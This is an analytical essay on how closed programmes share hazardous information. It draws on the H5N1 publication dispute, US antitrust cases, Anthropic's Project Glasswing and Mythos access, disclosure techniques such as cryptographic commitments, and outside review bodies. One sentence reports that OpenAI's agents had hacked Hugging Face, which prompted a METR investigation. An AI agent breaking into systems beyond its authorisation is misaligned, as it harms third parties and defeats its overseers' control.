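In 2011 and 2012 the US government tried and failed to set up a closed group to share dangerous biological research. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each led a team that altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The natural virus rarely passed between people, but the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* counts 364 deaths among 615 confirmed human cases by February 2013.

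The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed the two papers in autumn 2011. It recommended publishing the general findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The government would then give those details to researchers and health officials who had a legitimate need for them. The journals, *Nature* and *Science*, agreed in principle to leave out the details if the government built a system for sharing them, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

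No such system existed. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that the security scholar John Steinbruner and his colleagues had studied a similar case about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need one. Officials now had to design it while two finished papers awaited publication.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together a small group of experts, mostly in influenza and public health. They preferred full publication and concluded that redaction was "not viable" for the two H5N1 papers. The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012), which reprints their conclusions, gives two reasons: the public-health need was urgent, and a system for redaction would be difficult to create quickly under many national and international laws.

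Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, later asked who would hold the data, what the criteria for access would be, who would apply them, and how anything could stay confidential once it reached a university (National Academies, *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*, 2017). The Congressional Research Service adds that someone would have had to choose a penalty for passing the details on.

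Restricting publication of the flu research also raised legal problems. US export rules exempt basic research that scientists share openly, but a government review before publication could remove the exemption. An American laboratory might then have needed a licence to discuss its results with a foreign colleague in the same building. Under a 2011 international agreement, countries that supplied flu samples were also to share in the benefits of research on them. If the United States withheld results, those countries might have stopped sending samples, which would have made it harder to spot a pandemic early.

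The board reversed its advice at the end of March. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further changes. One reason was the lack of a sharing system, but the majority also thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and that the details might help health officials watch for dangerous mutations. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data could directly help someone do harm. The papers appeared in May and June.

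Both sides of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) agreed that the government still urgently needed a way to share sensitive research selectively. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained that the recommendations "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. *Nature* decided not to limit any future paper to selected readers, while the editors of *Science* supported an international system for restricting access in this way.

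The WHO group was not neutral, since flu researchers and health officials had the most to gain from seeing the details. But the US health department, which had endorsed selective sharing, also rejected it as infeasible for these papers. The leak model also suggests that if 1,000 people had needed the method, each with a 0.5% yearly chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak within a year would have been over 99%, and the method would have stayed dangerous long afterwards.

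An AI developer has an easier task because it can let people use a model without giving them a copy. That settles Campbell's question of who holds the data, but not what the criteria should be or who should apply them.

### Associated Press and the competitor's veto

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main US competition law, and it matters more for lists and AI programmes run by businesses than for groups of states. Section 1 prohibits agreements between separate businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", without a detailed inquiry into their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

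The Associated Press (AP) was a news-gathering cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers. Members could not sell their news to outsiders, so a newspaper that AP refused to admit could not get the members' reports or AP's own. AP had once given every member an absolute veto over the admission of local competitors. After an Illinois court ruled against this, the organisation re-formed in New York and let four fifths of all members overrule a competitor's protest.

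By 1942 the Associated Press required only a majority vote to admit a new member, but an applicant also had to pay if a competing member objected. A new morning paper in New York would have owed about $1.4 million. An applicant that competed with no existing member could join without paying.

In 1945 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Associated Press (AP) rules on admitting new members were illegal on their face. AP argued that its news was not indispensable because other agencies also sold news. The Court rejected this defence because a newspaper without AP's news was still at a disadvantage. It also stated that good motives could not save an illegal agreement, so a club cannot defend a restriction simply by showing that it meant well.

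The remedy still let AP restrict admission, but members in the same city and part of the market as an applicant could have no power over the conditions of its entry. AP's rules also had to state that it would ignore a new member's effect on competition. This suggests that a modern club is much safer asking every applicant for evidence of good security than letting a member decide whether its rival has provided enough.

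Later courts have not applied the Associated Press (AP) ruling to every selective group. According to Syfert's *Associated Press v. United States*, an index of rulings that cite the case, an appeals court distinguished the Hollywood Foreign Press Association from AP in 2022. The court described AP as a large organisation that explicitly excluded competitors and forbade members to deal with outsiders.

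### Northwest Wholesale Stationers and the need for market power

The Court was more sympathetic to a club in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985). Northwest was a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops. In 1978 it expelled a member, Pacific, without notice, explanation or hearing. Pacific could still buy at the ordinary price but lost its yearly rebate, worth about $10,000. Pacific believed the other members were punishing it for running a competing wholesale business. Northwest said it expelled Pacific for failing to report a change of ownership.

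The U.S. Supreme Court held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal, because cooperatives can help small shops compete and need reasonable rules to function. The per se rule would apply only if Pacific showed that Northwest had market power or exclusive access to something businesses needed to compete. Otherwise, a court should weigh the effects under the rule of reason.

The lack of a hearing did not change the result, because competition law does not itself require fair procedure. But the true reason for an expulsion can matter. If Northwest had used the ownership rule as a pretext for punishing a competitor, a court could have counted that against it. An AI company that rejected a rival for poor security would therefore be in a weak position if it had admitted customers with worse security.

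### Singh's case against Project Glasswing

In *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic’s Project Glasswing and the ‘AI Avengers’*, Madhavi Singh, who works on competition law at Yale, applies Section 1 to Anthropic's first group of Mythos partners. One of the paper's main claims is that powerful companies may start to behave alike in the market if they share technical data and "best practices" in private. The Justice Department has made clear that exchanging information can be illegal even if nobody fixes a price.

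Singh also claims that Glasswing could amount to a group boycott. Google could use Mythos to find and fix flaws in its browser, while smaller competitors could not do the same for their products. Once similar models became widely available, attackers could use them to look for the flaws that remained, and the excluded companies would be easier targets. CrowdStrike, a large security firm, also got access before its smaller competitors.

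Singh found it unclear why the club included Google but not OpenAI, Meta or Oracle. She also warned that AI companies have exaggerated dangers before. OpenAI initially held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, but the large-scale harm it feared did not follow the release. GPT-2 is not a very close comparison, because by Singh's account Mythos had found thousands of security flaws in a single day.

She wants Anthropic to seek a business review letter, and does not ask for the group to be dissolved. In such a letter, the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. Officials could examine how long the exclusive access should last and whether members were using the model only for security. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department issued these letters quickly for medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate. A letter makes government action less likely but does not rule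 it out, and a private company could still sue.

### The safety-based reply

Anthropic's best defence is that restricting access to Mythos Preview made it possible to share the model. It judged the model too dangerous for general release, so the realistic alternative in April may have been to share it with nobody outside the company. In *Northwest*, the Court recalled that college football needs some limits on competition for there to be a product to sell. By the same reasoning, letting 50 vetted organisations use a dangerous model can increase competition compared with letting nobody use it. This argument is more persuasive in court than good intentions, which the Court dismissed in *Associated Press*.

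The boycott claim also depends on who made the decision to exclude. AP's members had agreed with one another to shut out competitors. Each Glasswing member had an arrangement with Anthropic, but nothing public shows that Google or CrowdStrike could block an applicant. A supplier that chooses its own customers usually has more legal freedom than competitors acting together.

Section 2 of the Sherman Act limits that freedom by forbidding a single company to monopolise a market by unfair means. *Antitrust for the AI Era* (Kanter, 2026) cites a 2020 appeals ruling that a refusal to cooperate with rivals can sometimes be illegal. The leading case involved companies that had worked together for years on a joint product. An AI developer would probably run a greater legal risk by suddenly cutting off an established partner than by turning away a company it had never worked with.

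Outsiders also gained from Glasswing. When a member fixes an operating system, everyone who uses it is safer, including the customers of excluded firms. But this doesn't help a small browser maker whose code Mythos has not examined. Singh's objection is strongest for firms like this, and Anthropic could have answered it more convincingly with clear criteria and a date for reconsidering those it left out.

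The objection has weakened since Anthropic opened Mythos to applications in October. Other developers now also offer strong security models, so it is harder to show that Anthropic controls something competitors cannot do without. The conflict may be more serious for the rival makers of security scanners that had to wait for Mythos.

### What the exemptions for sharing threat information cover

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from competition law when they exchange signs of an attack, or ways to defend against one, for security purposes. If two Glasswing members told each other how to block an attack on software they both use, the exemption would probably cover them. This partly answers Singh's worry about information sharing.

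It does not answer her worry about exclusion. The same law expressly does not permit boycotts, market-sharing, monopolisation, or exchanges of prices or plans for future competition. Deciding which companies may use Mythos also differs from sharing a warning. Congress set the law to expire in September 2025. It lapsed for several weeks that autumn before Congress temporarily extended it, so a club that relies on it has to check that it is still in force.

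Singh mentions plans for a centre, supervised by the Department of Homeland Security, where AI companies could exchange information about threats. In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for AI laboratories that share such information, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Both ideas could spread warnings faster, but neither would give a bank or security firm access to a model that an AI company had refused it.

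AI companies have also asked for a much broader exemption that would let them agree to slow development. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the companies to protect their position from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that the companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety.

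The legal risk is real enough to explain why the companies want protection. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI, relying on the companies' own public statements. But an exemption for agreements about the pace of development would not necessarily protect a decision to refuse a customer, which raises different questions.

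The government's part in choosing trusted partners under Executive Order 14409 may not protect the companies either. The order is not legislation, and in *Associated Press* the Court observed that Congress had legislated expressly when it wanted to let cooperatives interfere with competition. Even an exemption from Congress might come with conditions. In a 1963 case about the New York Stock Exchange, the Court accepted that Congress had allowed exchanges to regulate themselves, but did not accept that they could cut off a broker's connections without notice, reasons or a chance to reply.

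## What can a club publish without revealing the hazard?

A club can safely publish its rules, most of its totals and, after a delay, many of the details behind them. Totals need care because a reader who compares two reports can sometimes work out a single member's figures. While a record must stay secret, a club can publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that lets anyone check, once the record is released, that it has not been changed. Anthropic has done this for thousands of software flaws, but has published much less about how it runs its access programmes.

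### Four kinds of disclosure

| Kind | Examples | What an outsider can check | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and criteria | Entry requirements, grounds for refusal, who decides | Whether the rules are clear and when they changed | Which credentials to fake |
| Counts and outcomes | Applications, refusals, breaches, flaws fixed | Whether the club meets its own deadlines and treats similar applicants alike | One member's figures, if a category is small |
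| Delayed detail | The reasons for an old refusal, a full account of a fixed flaw | Whether a past decision made sense | Methods that still work on systems nobody has updated |
| Proofs about secrets | A commitment to a sealed record, a total computed from sealed records | Whether the club has altered a record since it made the commitment | Very little, if the club sets up the proof properly |

Publishing a club's rules reveals almost nothing about the hazard, but it does not show whether the host follows them. Counts help show this. For example, the embargo dates published for linux-distros showed which reports had exceeded the list's embargo limit.

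Old versions of the rules are also worth keeping online. Otherwise only someone with a saved copy will notice when a passage is deleted, as Anthropic's grounds for refusal were.

### How a table can expose one firm

Suppose an AI company reports every month how many serious flaws the members of its trusted-access programme have found in their own systems and not yet fixed.

| Sector | Members in March | Unfixed flaws in March | Members in April | Unfixed flaws in April |
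|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 14 | 322 | 14 | 318 |
| Hospitals | 9 | 187 | 9 | 191 |
| Water companies | 3 | 41 | 4 | 98 |

The table doesn't name the companies, but a water company announced in an April press release that it had joined. An attacker can subtract 41 from 98 and conclude that the newcomer has about 57 serious flaws. That figure is exact only if the other three companies' total did not change. If their total usually changes by three or four a month, the newcomer probably has between 53 and 61, which is precise enough for someone choosing a target.

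Members can work out even more, because each can also subtract its own figure. In a sector with only two members, each can calculate the other's figure exactly.

Members' own announcements cause the same problem. If three of the four water companies published their figures, anyone could subtract them from the sector total to find the fourth company's figure. Anthropic avoided this when it reported that one Glasswing partner, Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. It gave the total for all partners only as "more than ten thousand" serious flaws, so subtracting Cloudflare's 400 reveals nothing useful about any other partner.

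There are four common remedies, and each takes something away from honest readers too.

| Remedy | What the club would publish | What the attacker could work out | What other readers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider bands | "0–99" for water companies in both months | The newcomer has at most 99 flaws | Any change smaller than the band |
| Longer periods | One table a year, during which five water companies joined | Roughly how many flaws the five have between them | Early warning of a problem |
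| Merged categories | Hospitals and water companies together: 228, then 289 | The newcomer has between 31 and 91, if the other members' total can move by 30 a month | Comparisons between the two sectors |
| Delay | The original table, a year late | About 57, but the company has had a year to fix them | The chance to object in time |

None of these remedies is reliable alone. A band still reveals a rise when the total moves into a higher band, and a yearly table doesn't help if only one water company joined that year. Merging categories fails if the club publishes a separate figure for hospitals elsewhere, since anyone can subtract it from the merged total. A club should combine at least two remedies, choose its categories before it sees the figures, and use the same categories in everything it publishes.

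### The legal bands for secret national-security demands

US law already has a scheme for reporting on secret orders. The government can order phone and internet companies to hand over customers' data for national-security investigations, and it often forbids them to reveal the order. Some of these orders are national security letters, which the FBI issues without a judge, and others are made under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 lets a company choose among four ways of reporting how many orders it has received.

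| Width of the bands | How often | What the company may separate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Twice a year | Letters and different kinds of court order |
| 500 | Twice a year | Letters and court orders |
| 250 | Twice a year | Nothing; one total for all demands |
| 100 | Once a year, for a period that ended at least a year earlier | Nothing; one total for all demands |

A company can report in narrower bands only if it reports fewer categories or waits longer to publish. In the two formats that separate letters from court orders, it must also wait 540 days before it counts the first order for a new product. Otherwise, as with the water company, suspects might learn from a sudden rise that investigators could now read messages on that product.

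An AI club could copy this trade-off when reporting its members' flaws, but the bands would be a bad way to report breaches. The lowest band starts at zero, so "0–99 breaches" could mean no breaches or 99. Once a club has contained a breach, knowing only that it happened is of little use to an attacker, so the club can publish an exact total for the whole programme without naming the sectors affected.

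Who chooses the bands also matters. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish more precise figures than the government allowed, and a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2023. An AI company that sets its own bands, by contrast, might choose wide ones to hide an embarrassing number.

### How a cryptographic commitment works

A commitment relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns any document into a short code of fixed length. Changing one comma in the document gives a completely different code. With a good function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the code or make two documents with the same code.

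Suppose a club refuses an applicant and wants to be able to prove two years later that it has not rewritten its reasons.

1. The club writes a record of the applicant, the decision and the reasons.
2. It generates a long random number and adds it to the record.
3. It puts both through a hash function, such as SHA-3, and publishes the resulting code.
4. Someone outside the club saves a dated copy of the code.
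5. Two years later, the club publishes the record and the random number. Anyone can put them through the same function and see whether the codes match.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, an attacker who knew the club's standard wording could write out "Refused: inadequate security" for each of 5,000 water companies, compute all the codes in well under a second, and identify the company by finding the code that matched the published one. With a 256-bit random number, the attacker would also have to guess the number, which is infeasible.

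A commitment proves that the document existed when the club published the code. The document may still be false, since the club can commit to an invented reason. The club can also commit to two versions and later open the more flattering one, or it can leave out an awkward case. If the club numbers its commitments and has to open every one, it can no longer choose between versions, but outsiders still need another way to notice a missing case.

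A club that wants to publish its reasons but never the applicant's name needs a separate cryptographic commitment for each, because nobody can check a commitment to the full document against a redacted copy.

### Anthropic's commitments for flaws found by Mythos

Anthropic has used commitments since the day it announced Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so they could describe very few. For some of the others they published SHA-3 codes, including for attacks on web browsers, a way past a phone's lock screen and weaknesses in cryptography software. They promised to replace each code with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. They acknowledged in a footnote that the committed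 files "could be empty".

In May Anthropic started a public ledger of flaws in open-source software. It had 7,349 entries by 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026). Each entry at first shows only a code and a date. After Anthropic reports the flaw to the software's maintainers, the entry also shows its status and severity. The name of the software and the type of flaw are added only when the agreed period of secrecy ends. Readers can then download the original document and check that it matches the entry's code.

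Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each document and does not mention an added random value. Omitting one is probably safe for these records, because they include a long technical description, steps for reproducing the flaw and a code for the sample attack, and an outsider could hardly guess all of that word for word. It would be unsafe for a two-line record of a refusal, which an outsider might guess.

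The "date committed" in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the code or put it online. To check a date, a sceptical reader therefore needs a copy of the ledger that somebody saved at the time.

Anthropic never deletes a code, but it can withdraw an entry, for example because the flaw was already known or because someone edited the document. If it withdraws an entry before revealing the flaw, outsiders see only the code, the date and the word "withdrawn". Anthropic had withdrawn 419 entries by November. There is no sign that it used withdrawals to hide anything, but a company could. Giving a broad reason for each withdrawal would reveal almost nothing about the flaw.

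Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure ledger has been most useful for showing when the company was late. In June, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found ten unrevealed flaws that had passed the usual 90-day limit, as he reported in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. By late July there were more than 150, and Anthropic had not updated the ledger since its launch, according to his *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026). Anthropic updated it in late August.

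Some of the delays may have been legitimate, because Anthropic's policy allows extensions and usually a 45-day wait after a fix. Garrity complained that these exceptions made it hard to tell when a deadline had passed. He also noticed that the ledger left out a FreeBSD flaw Anthropic had announced in April. That flaw is now on the dashboard.

### Verified totals about sealed court orders

When only one party makes commitments, nobody else can tell what it has left out. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for secret court orders in which several parties keep records of the same event. US federal judges approve orders that make technology companies hand over a suspect's e-mails or other data. Judges usually seal these orders so that the suspect does not find out, and many remain sealed long after the investigation ends. The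 public therefore knows little about how often judges approve them, or whether investigators stay within their terms.

In this system, judges, investigators and companies each publish cryptographic commitments to what they did, so an order leaves traces in several places. They also publish zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about secret documents is true without revealing anything else about them. One such proof could show that the investigators' request matched the judge's order. The courts produce totals through secure multi-party computation, which lets them add up their figures without showing them to one another.

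Suppose judges A, B and C approved 4, 7 and 2 orders. To add these numbers, each judge splits their own into three random pieces that sum to it, keeps one piece and gives one to each colleague.

| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Secret number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 11 | −9 | 2 | 4 |
| Judge B | −3 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Judge C | 5 | 1 | −4 | 2 |
| Sum each judge announces | 13 | −2 | 2 | Total: 13 |

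Each judge adds up the pieces they hold and announces the result. The three results add up to 13, the correct total, but nobody has seen another judge's number. (A real system does the arithmetic slightly differently so that the pieces give nothing away.)

Frankle and colleagues built a prototype and tested it at the scale of the federal court system. Hundreds of judges exchanging pieces would be slow, so the prototype followed the hierarchy of the courts and had a small number of higher courts do the joint calculation. The researchers found this efficient enough to be practical. However, the tests measured computing performance, and the design largely relies on judges to record their orders honestly.

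Secure computation protects the figures while the courts add them up, but the total can still reveal them. If only two judges take part, each can subtract their own number from the total and learn the other's. The courts still have to decide whether the total is safe to publish.

A single AI company has all its refusals in one database, so it can count them without secure computation. Secure computation would be more useful between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, could use it to count the applicants both had refused without exchanging lists of names.

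A club could more easily borrow the idea of having several parties record the same event. A refused applicant knows about its own refusal, so the club could give it a receipt with the date, the outcome and the random number used to create a published commitment. If the club later reported 150 refusals but left out one for which an applicant held a receipt, outsiders could detect the omission.

### What Project Glasswing has published

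Anthropic promised in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its launch announcement of 7 April, to publish a report within 90 days (by 6 July). The report would cover what the company had learned, and the fixed flaws and improvements it could disclose.

On 22 May, an update under the same title, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave the first substantial figures. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and most partners had found hundreds each. Anthropic said it could publish only totals and examples until users had installed the fixes.

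Anthropic arguably kept its promise of a 90-day report with the May update, more than six weeks early. The update contained lessons, counts and advice for defenders, but Anthropic called it an initial update and said much more detail would come later. In June the security blog flyingpenguin, which published *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), was still telling readers to wait for the report due on 6 July. No separate report seems to have appeared by that date.

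Anthropic repeated the figure of 10,000 when it expanded the programme in June. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) later gave a total of more than 33,000 serious flaws. That total appears to cover more than the partners' own software, so the difference between the two figures does not show how many flaws the partners had found in the meantime.

Outsiders cannot check the partners' total. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that if Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly fixes it, the flaw never appears on Anthropic's dashboard. Soon after the May update, the security expert Bruce Schneier criticised its lack of detail in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He found "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking readers to trust it. Some of that secrecy was unavoidable, since almost none of the flaws had been fixed by then.

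The open-source figures are much easier to check, because maintainers and public databases have their own records. The table combines Anthropic's figures with counts from June (Garrity), September (VulnCheck, 2026) and November (VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

| Open-source software | May and June | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
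| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 1,611 | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Entries marked as fixed | 27 | 202 | 217 |

VulnCheck called the small number of fixes "damning". Anthropic's dashboard gives a higher figure, 629 known patches. The most likely explanation is that the ledger marks a flaw as fixed only once its details are public, while the dashboard also counts patches for flaws that are still secret. Even by the dashboard's count, maintainers had fixed only about an eighth of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

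The two sides also disagree about accuracy. According to Anthropic, 94.2% of the findings that outside security firms reviewed were real. VulnCheck found this hard to reconcile with the growing number of duplicates. But Anthropic's published definition counts duplicates as real, along with genuine bugs that the maintainers will probably never fix. The percentage therefore measures how often the reported bugs exist, and is a weaker guide to whether the reports are useful.

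The 94.2% figure also leaves out most of the reports maintainers received. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers wanted them that way. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. The 94.2% doesn't cover that service, so the rejections don't disprove it, but a maintainer's verdict is better evidence of usefulness than the company's own percentage.

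When three of its totals fell between October and November, Anthropic explained that it had found duplicates and stopped counting them. Without that note, readers might have suspected the company of hiding reports.

These figures all concern flaws and do not show how many organisations applied to Glasswing, how many Anthropic turned away or whether any member misused the model.

### The confidentiality change of May 2026

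At first, Glasswing partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported on 18 May that Anthropic was changing this. According to Quartz, partners could now reveal that they belonged to Glasswing and share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers or the public. They still had to follow the usual rules on giving developers time to fix a flaw.

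Anthropic said the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them if their membership became known. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA", but that the confidentiality protections were in the agreements partners signed.

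The original rule protected members at the expense of outsiders. A bank that found a flaw in software used across the industry could not warn a smaller bank that was not a partner. Representative Josh Gottheimer made this objection in a letter to Anthropic on the day Reuters reported the rule change. Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before, so his letter cannot have caused the change, although he was not the only critic.

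The new terms leave each partner free to stay silent. That is reasonable for a flaw in a company's own product, but less so for one in shared software, where other users may be at risk. A stricter rule would require a partner to report such a flaw to whoever maintains the software, even if the partner tells no one else.

### A model report for an AI access programme

The report below is for an imaginary programme with one host, and all its figures are invented. It covers six months and comes out three months after that period ends. The sectors are large, and the flaws are reported only as a range for the total, so that nobody can work out a new member's figures by subtraction.

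| Item | January to June 2027 (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Rules | Version 4, in force since 10 February; earlier versions remain online |
| Members at the end of June | 1,480: technology 610; finance 470; health, energy, water and transport 400 |
| Applications | 700: 640 new and 60 carried over |
| Outcomes | 430 approved, 150 refused, 50 withdrawn by the applicant, 70 pending |
| Main reason for refusal | Identity not confirmed 62; weak security 48; purpose outside the rules 30; confidential 10 |
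| Time to decide | Half within 9 days; the longest took 71 |
| Applicants that compete with the host | 22 of 40 approved, compared with 408 of 540 others |
| Requests to reconsider a refusal | 35, of which 8 succeeded and count as approvals above |
| Members suspended | 14: 6 restored, 5 removed, 3 under review |
| Confirmed breaches | 2: one at a member, one at a supplier to the host |
| Serious flaws found by members | 4,000–4,999, of which 2,000–2,999 fixed |
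| Refusals from two years ago | 240 due for release: 232 published without names, 8 held back for another year |
| Commitments | 580 published, one for each decision; none withdrawn |
| Outside check | A cleared reviewer compared 60 random records with these figures; the host corrected two errors |

Readers of this report could see that the host approved 55% of its competitors and 76% of everyone else. The gap would give a journalist or a competition authority a specific question to ask, though it would not prove favouritism, because the competitors might have wanted riskier kinds of access. An attacker would gain nothing from these figures.

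## Who can inspect a closed club from outside?

A cleared reviewer is an outsider authorised to see hazard information in order to check a closed club. Smallpox laboratories, nuclear power stations and intelligence agencies all have reviewers of roughly this kind. AI companies gave some outsiders unusually deep access in 2026. The reviews that followed covered the models and the companies' internal safeguards, but not the companies' decisions about whom to admit to their trusted-access programmes.

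### The terms of a review

Suppose an AI company refuses 150 applicants in six months and says it treated its competitors fairly. It cannot publish the application files, because they describe the applicants' security weaknesses. A cleared reviewer could read them and report, for example, that the company demanded more evidence from competitors than from other applicants. The reviewer's credibility depends on the terms of the job.

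A company that appoints and pays its reviewer can replace one who finds fault, which gives the reviewer a reason to be lenient. Having an outside body appoint the reviewer for a fixed term removes much of this pressure. The reviewer should also choose which files to read. If the company chooses them, it can leave out the embarrassing ones without lying about the rest.

Deciding who may edit the report is harder. A company should not show outsiders the weak points in its safeguards unless it can stop those details from being published, but it could use the same power to cut criticism. One compromise is to let the company remove only hazardous information and have the reviewer tell readers about each removal and whether the conclusions depended on it.

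METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, already attaches a statement of this sort to its work. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) followed six days at OpenAI, after the company's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. A veto over the whole report is much worse than a redaction, because readers may never learn that the report existed.

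Every reviewer is another person who could leak the secret. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and tried but failed to reach internal data in May. METR believes they saw nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near-misses. A host can reduce this risk by having reviewers work on the host's premises and computers, though it can then see more of what they do.

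### How WHO inspects the smallpox laboratories

After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, governments agreed to keep the remaining virus in only two places. Today these are the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and a Russian laboratory called Vector, near Novosibirsk.

About every two years, WHO sends biosafety experts from several countries to each laboratory. They check things such as air filters, protective suits, staff training and sample inventories, and WHO publishes their reports. The reports show whether a laboratory keeps good records without revealing how to grow the virus.

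The inspectors work for WHO, not the laboratories. WHO's governing assembly, where every member state has a vote, has debated for decades whether the two countries that hold smallpox should destroy their stocks. Countries that hold none, but would suffer if it escaped, can therefore use the assembly to question those that do, and few closed clubs give people at risk a comparable opportunity.

But the assembly's resolutions do not legally bind either host, so inspections depend on the hosts' consent. In January 2025 the United States gave a year's notice that it was leaving WHO.

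Inspectors also visit only the laboratories that are supposed to have the smallpox virus. In July 2014 government scientists found forgotten vials of it, dating from the 1950s, in a storage room on a research campus near Washington. An inspection in Atlanta, however thorough, would have missed them. Similarly, a reviewer who checked only an AI programme's approved members would have missed the group that apparently gained access to Mythos Preview through a vendor.

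### Confidential ratings for nuclear power stations

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. They feared that another accident at any company's reactor would turn the public against all of them. Every company that runs a US nuclear power station belongs to INPO.

INPO's teams include staff from other companies' plants. They typically visit each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 to 5. The chief executives of the member companies see the ratings, but the public does not. Keeping the ratings from the public makes it easier for engineers to admit mistakes, and sharing them among the chief executives means that one with a bad rating has to face the others. The industry's insurer also takes the ratings into account, so a poor one can cost the company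 money.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a public regulator, also oversees the plants in this private system. It licenses them, keeps its own inspectors on site, publishes its findings and can order a reactor to shut down. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the problems fixed. This peer pressure had much more effect after the NRC closed the plant. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left.

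INPO's secrecy led to a court case that could matter for AI. INPO sent reports on safety incidents to the NRC, on condition that the NRC did not pass them on without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked for copies under the Freedom of Information Act, and the NRC refused.

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled seven to four for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It held that commercial information given voluntarily to the government is exempt from disclosure if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. The majority wanted to protect the government's supply of such information. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented, arguing that the new test removed an objective check on what companies and officials chose to call confidential.

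The court kept a stricter test for information the government compels companies to provide, but the Supreme Court abandoned that test in a separate 2019 case. Executive Order 14409 relies on voluntary cooperation, so a journalist who requested a developer's submissions under the Freedom of Information Act would probably not get them, even if they were unclassified.

INPO's confidential ratings of nuclear plants are tolerable because the public can also read the NRC's findings. No US agency licenses AI models or publishes regular inspections of access programmes. An AI club that copied INPO's secrecy would therefore leave the public with almost no information.

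### When a partner controls what the reviewer may see

Many democracies let a committee, judge or inspector general examine secret intelligence work. These reviewers often encounter originator control, the rule that an agency needs a partner's consent to pass on what that partner sent. If an agency treats its own reviewer as an outsider under this rule, a foreign government can decide whether the reviewer sees the material it sent.

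If a Belgian intelligence service sends its Dutch counterpart a tip about a suspect, the Dutch reviewer can examine how the Dutch service used the tip, but not whether the Belgians collected it lawfully. The Belgian reviewer has the opposite problem. Both reviewers could miss a mistake that passed from one service to the other, even if each did the job well.

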